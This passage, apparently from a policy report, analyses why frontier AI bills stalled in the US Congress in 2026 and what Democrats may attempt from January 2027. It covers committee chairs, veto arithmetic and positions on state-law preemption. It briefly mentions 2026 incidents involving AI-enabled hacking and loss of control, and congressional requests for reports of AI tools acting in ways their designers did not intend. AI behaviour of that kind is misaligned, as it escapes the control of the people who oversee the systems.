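The July attack killed nobody, and most Americans would not have noticed it. Solender points out that Congress tends to cooperate across parties after crises, as it did on the 2022 gun safety law, which passed about a month after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, thinks a crisis could build enough support to overcome Trump's opposition to AI rules, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). But the chip controls advanced without any deaths, so mass harm cannot be a requirement for a bill to advance. Mass harm probably matters more when leaders are reluctant to act.

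The recess explains why the House did nothing between mid-September and the election. It does not explain the lack of progress on frontier AI in the weeks after, when both chambers found time for a long permitting bill and for the negotiations over chips. The permitting bill had a head start because its sponsors finished their text before the recess, but the frontier negotiators could have used the recess to finish theirs.

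Trump never had to veto a frontier AI bill, because none reached him. His influence is visible only indirectly, in Johnson's warning against "smothering" innovation and in the lack of urgency among Republican leaders. Those leaders did go ahead with chip controls that resembled a measure the White House had fought, which suggests they will oppose the administration when they care enough. This evidence is limited, because Trump himself has repeatedly supported keeping Blackwell chips from China. A bill regulating American developers would challenge him more directly.

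The FRONTIER Act and the Senate draft both included an override of state laws, which the negotiators behind each were still arguing about in the autumn. Politico reported that Obernolte had not signed on to Trahan's new version, which would override only weaker state laws. An override would also affect more state laws each year. MeriTalk's *AI Civil Rights Act Returns as GOP Weighs Another Moratorium* cites a count of about 100 AI laws that 38 states adopted or enacted in 2025. But the AI Risk Evaluation Act has no clause on state law, and it did no better than the others. The dispute can explain why two texts stalled, but not why Congress ignored the rest.

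Two House committees share jurisdiction over the FRONTIER Act, and either chair could have delayed it. The chip bills also needed approval from several committees, and got it within weeks once leaders were interested. The Commerce chair co-wrote the Senate draft, so jurisdiction was hardly the obstacle there. The committees may cause more trouble in 2027, when some incoming chairs don't want a new panel to handle AI.

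**Unready text** looks like the weakest explanation because the FRONTIER Act and the AI Risk Evaluation Act were both complete by July, but neither had the support of a leader who could schedule a vote. The Senate draft had that support but still left questions about testing, the government's powers and the courts unresolved.

This mismatch was probably the main obstacle to a quick law. The president's hostility added to it, because Republican leaders had little reason to rush a bill he might veto. A deadlier incident might have forced Republican leaders to adopt one of the finished bills or complete their own, but none happened in 2026, so we cannot tell from that year's record.

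### What starts again in January

Sponsors will have to reintroduce every unfinished bill when the 120th Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, and Trahan must choose which version of the FRONTIER Act to offer. The AI LEAD Act will need a new lead Democrat because Durbin is retiring. Murphy, who wrote the AI Agent Accountability Act with Hawley, would be an obvious candidate. Cantwell's framework and the SAFE AI Act outline still need statutory text, so they would be less usable than the lapsed bills if an incident happened in January.

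New chairs will decide which of these bills get a markup.

| Committee | Chair from January | Bills it received in 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Senate Commerce | Cantwell, if she takes the post | AI Risk Evaluation Act, Future of AI Innovation Act |
| Senate Judiciary | A successor to Durbin as its senior Democrat | AI LEAD Act |
| House Science | Zoe Lofgren of California is seeking it | FRONTIER Act (in part), AI Security and Innovation Act |
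| House Energy and Commerce | A Democrat | FRONTIER Act (in part) |

Some Democrats want a separate committee for AI. Hickenlooper proposed a select committee in the Senate, and Lieu privately suggested a bipartisan one to House Democratic leaders. Jeffries, who is in line to become speaker, declined in October to rule out the idea, but Lau and colleagues cite a report that some incoming chairs were lobbying against it. Schumer has not taken a position, and Wyden, who will chair the Finance Committee, wants to see specifics. Cruz says taking AI away from his committee and others "makes no sense", according to the Associated Press (via WFTV).

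A panel would help most if it could report bills, since one group of members could then negotiate a whole text. Hickenlooper describes his panel as a complement to the existing committees, which suggests that they would keep the power to report bills. In that case the panel could hold useful hearings, but members would still have to get a bill through the same chairs, and setting up the panel could use up the weeks when Congress was most willing to act.

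Democrats will also gain the power to compel testimony and documents. In October, Lofgren and other senior House Democrats asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX to report cases in which their AI tools had acted in ways their designers did not intend. From January, they could subpoena companies that refused. Subpoenas would partly substitute for a reporting law, but they would cover only the companies and events that a committee chair chose to ask about.

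### The veto and the terms on offer

A bill that Trump opposes would need two-thirds of both chambers. If every member voted and every Democrat supported it, sponsors would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans. The FRONTIER Act had three Republican backers when Obernolte and Trahan introduced it. A bill that Trump would tolerate would be far easier to pass, because Senate Democrats need only four Republicans to get past a filibuster.

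Trump has sent mixed signals about using his veto. He has threatened to be "Mr. Veto", according to Common Dreams' *Oil Change International Response to House Vote*. On 1 December he said that he had the power of veto but that both sides wanted to make deals, according to WPXI's *The Latest*. The subject he mentioned was health care. Two days later he praised the permitting law as bipartisan while signing it. Sanders told NPR that he considers Trump persuadable on AI safety because Trump "changes his mind every day" (McQue, *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*). That habit would also make it risky for Republican members to rely on an early promise from Trump to sign a bill.

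Schumer has said that Democrats will act without Republicans if they have to, and that they could use reconciliation. A reconciliation bill would avoid the filibuster but not the veto, and safety duties would be hard to fit into one.

Cruz's position is the most informative on the Republican side. He hopes for "common ground" on catastrophic risk, and in September he was willing to negotiate over a duty of care and a power to block releases, which is much more than the White House has accepted. But his version would also override state laws, and the risks he named were biological and nuclear. Democrats would have to persuade him to add hacking and loss of control, the two dangers that the incidents of 2026 illustrated.

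Democratic leaders have described broader plans. Schumer's spokeswoman promised "comprehensive legislation" on national security, workers and consumers, and Schumer named the energy costs of data centers as a priority just after the election. Trahan plans to pursue independent evaluation of models and clearer liability. Hickenlooper also wants outside evaluation and would consider banning recursive self-improvement. Sanders still wants to ban superintelligence.

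A package with all of this would be slow to write and would lose the Republicans it needs. Cruz could probably accept Klobuchar's demand for government testing more easily than the other Democratic demands, since the two spent months working on a draft that included tests.

The next must-pass bill may be due in late March. The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026) reports that negotiators were discussing a stopgap law that would fund the government until then. If they agree on it, sponsors who want to attach a frontier AI measure to the next funding bill will have less than three months to finish a text and get the new chairs to approve it. After that, the usual opportunity would be the defense bill at the end of 2027.
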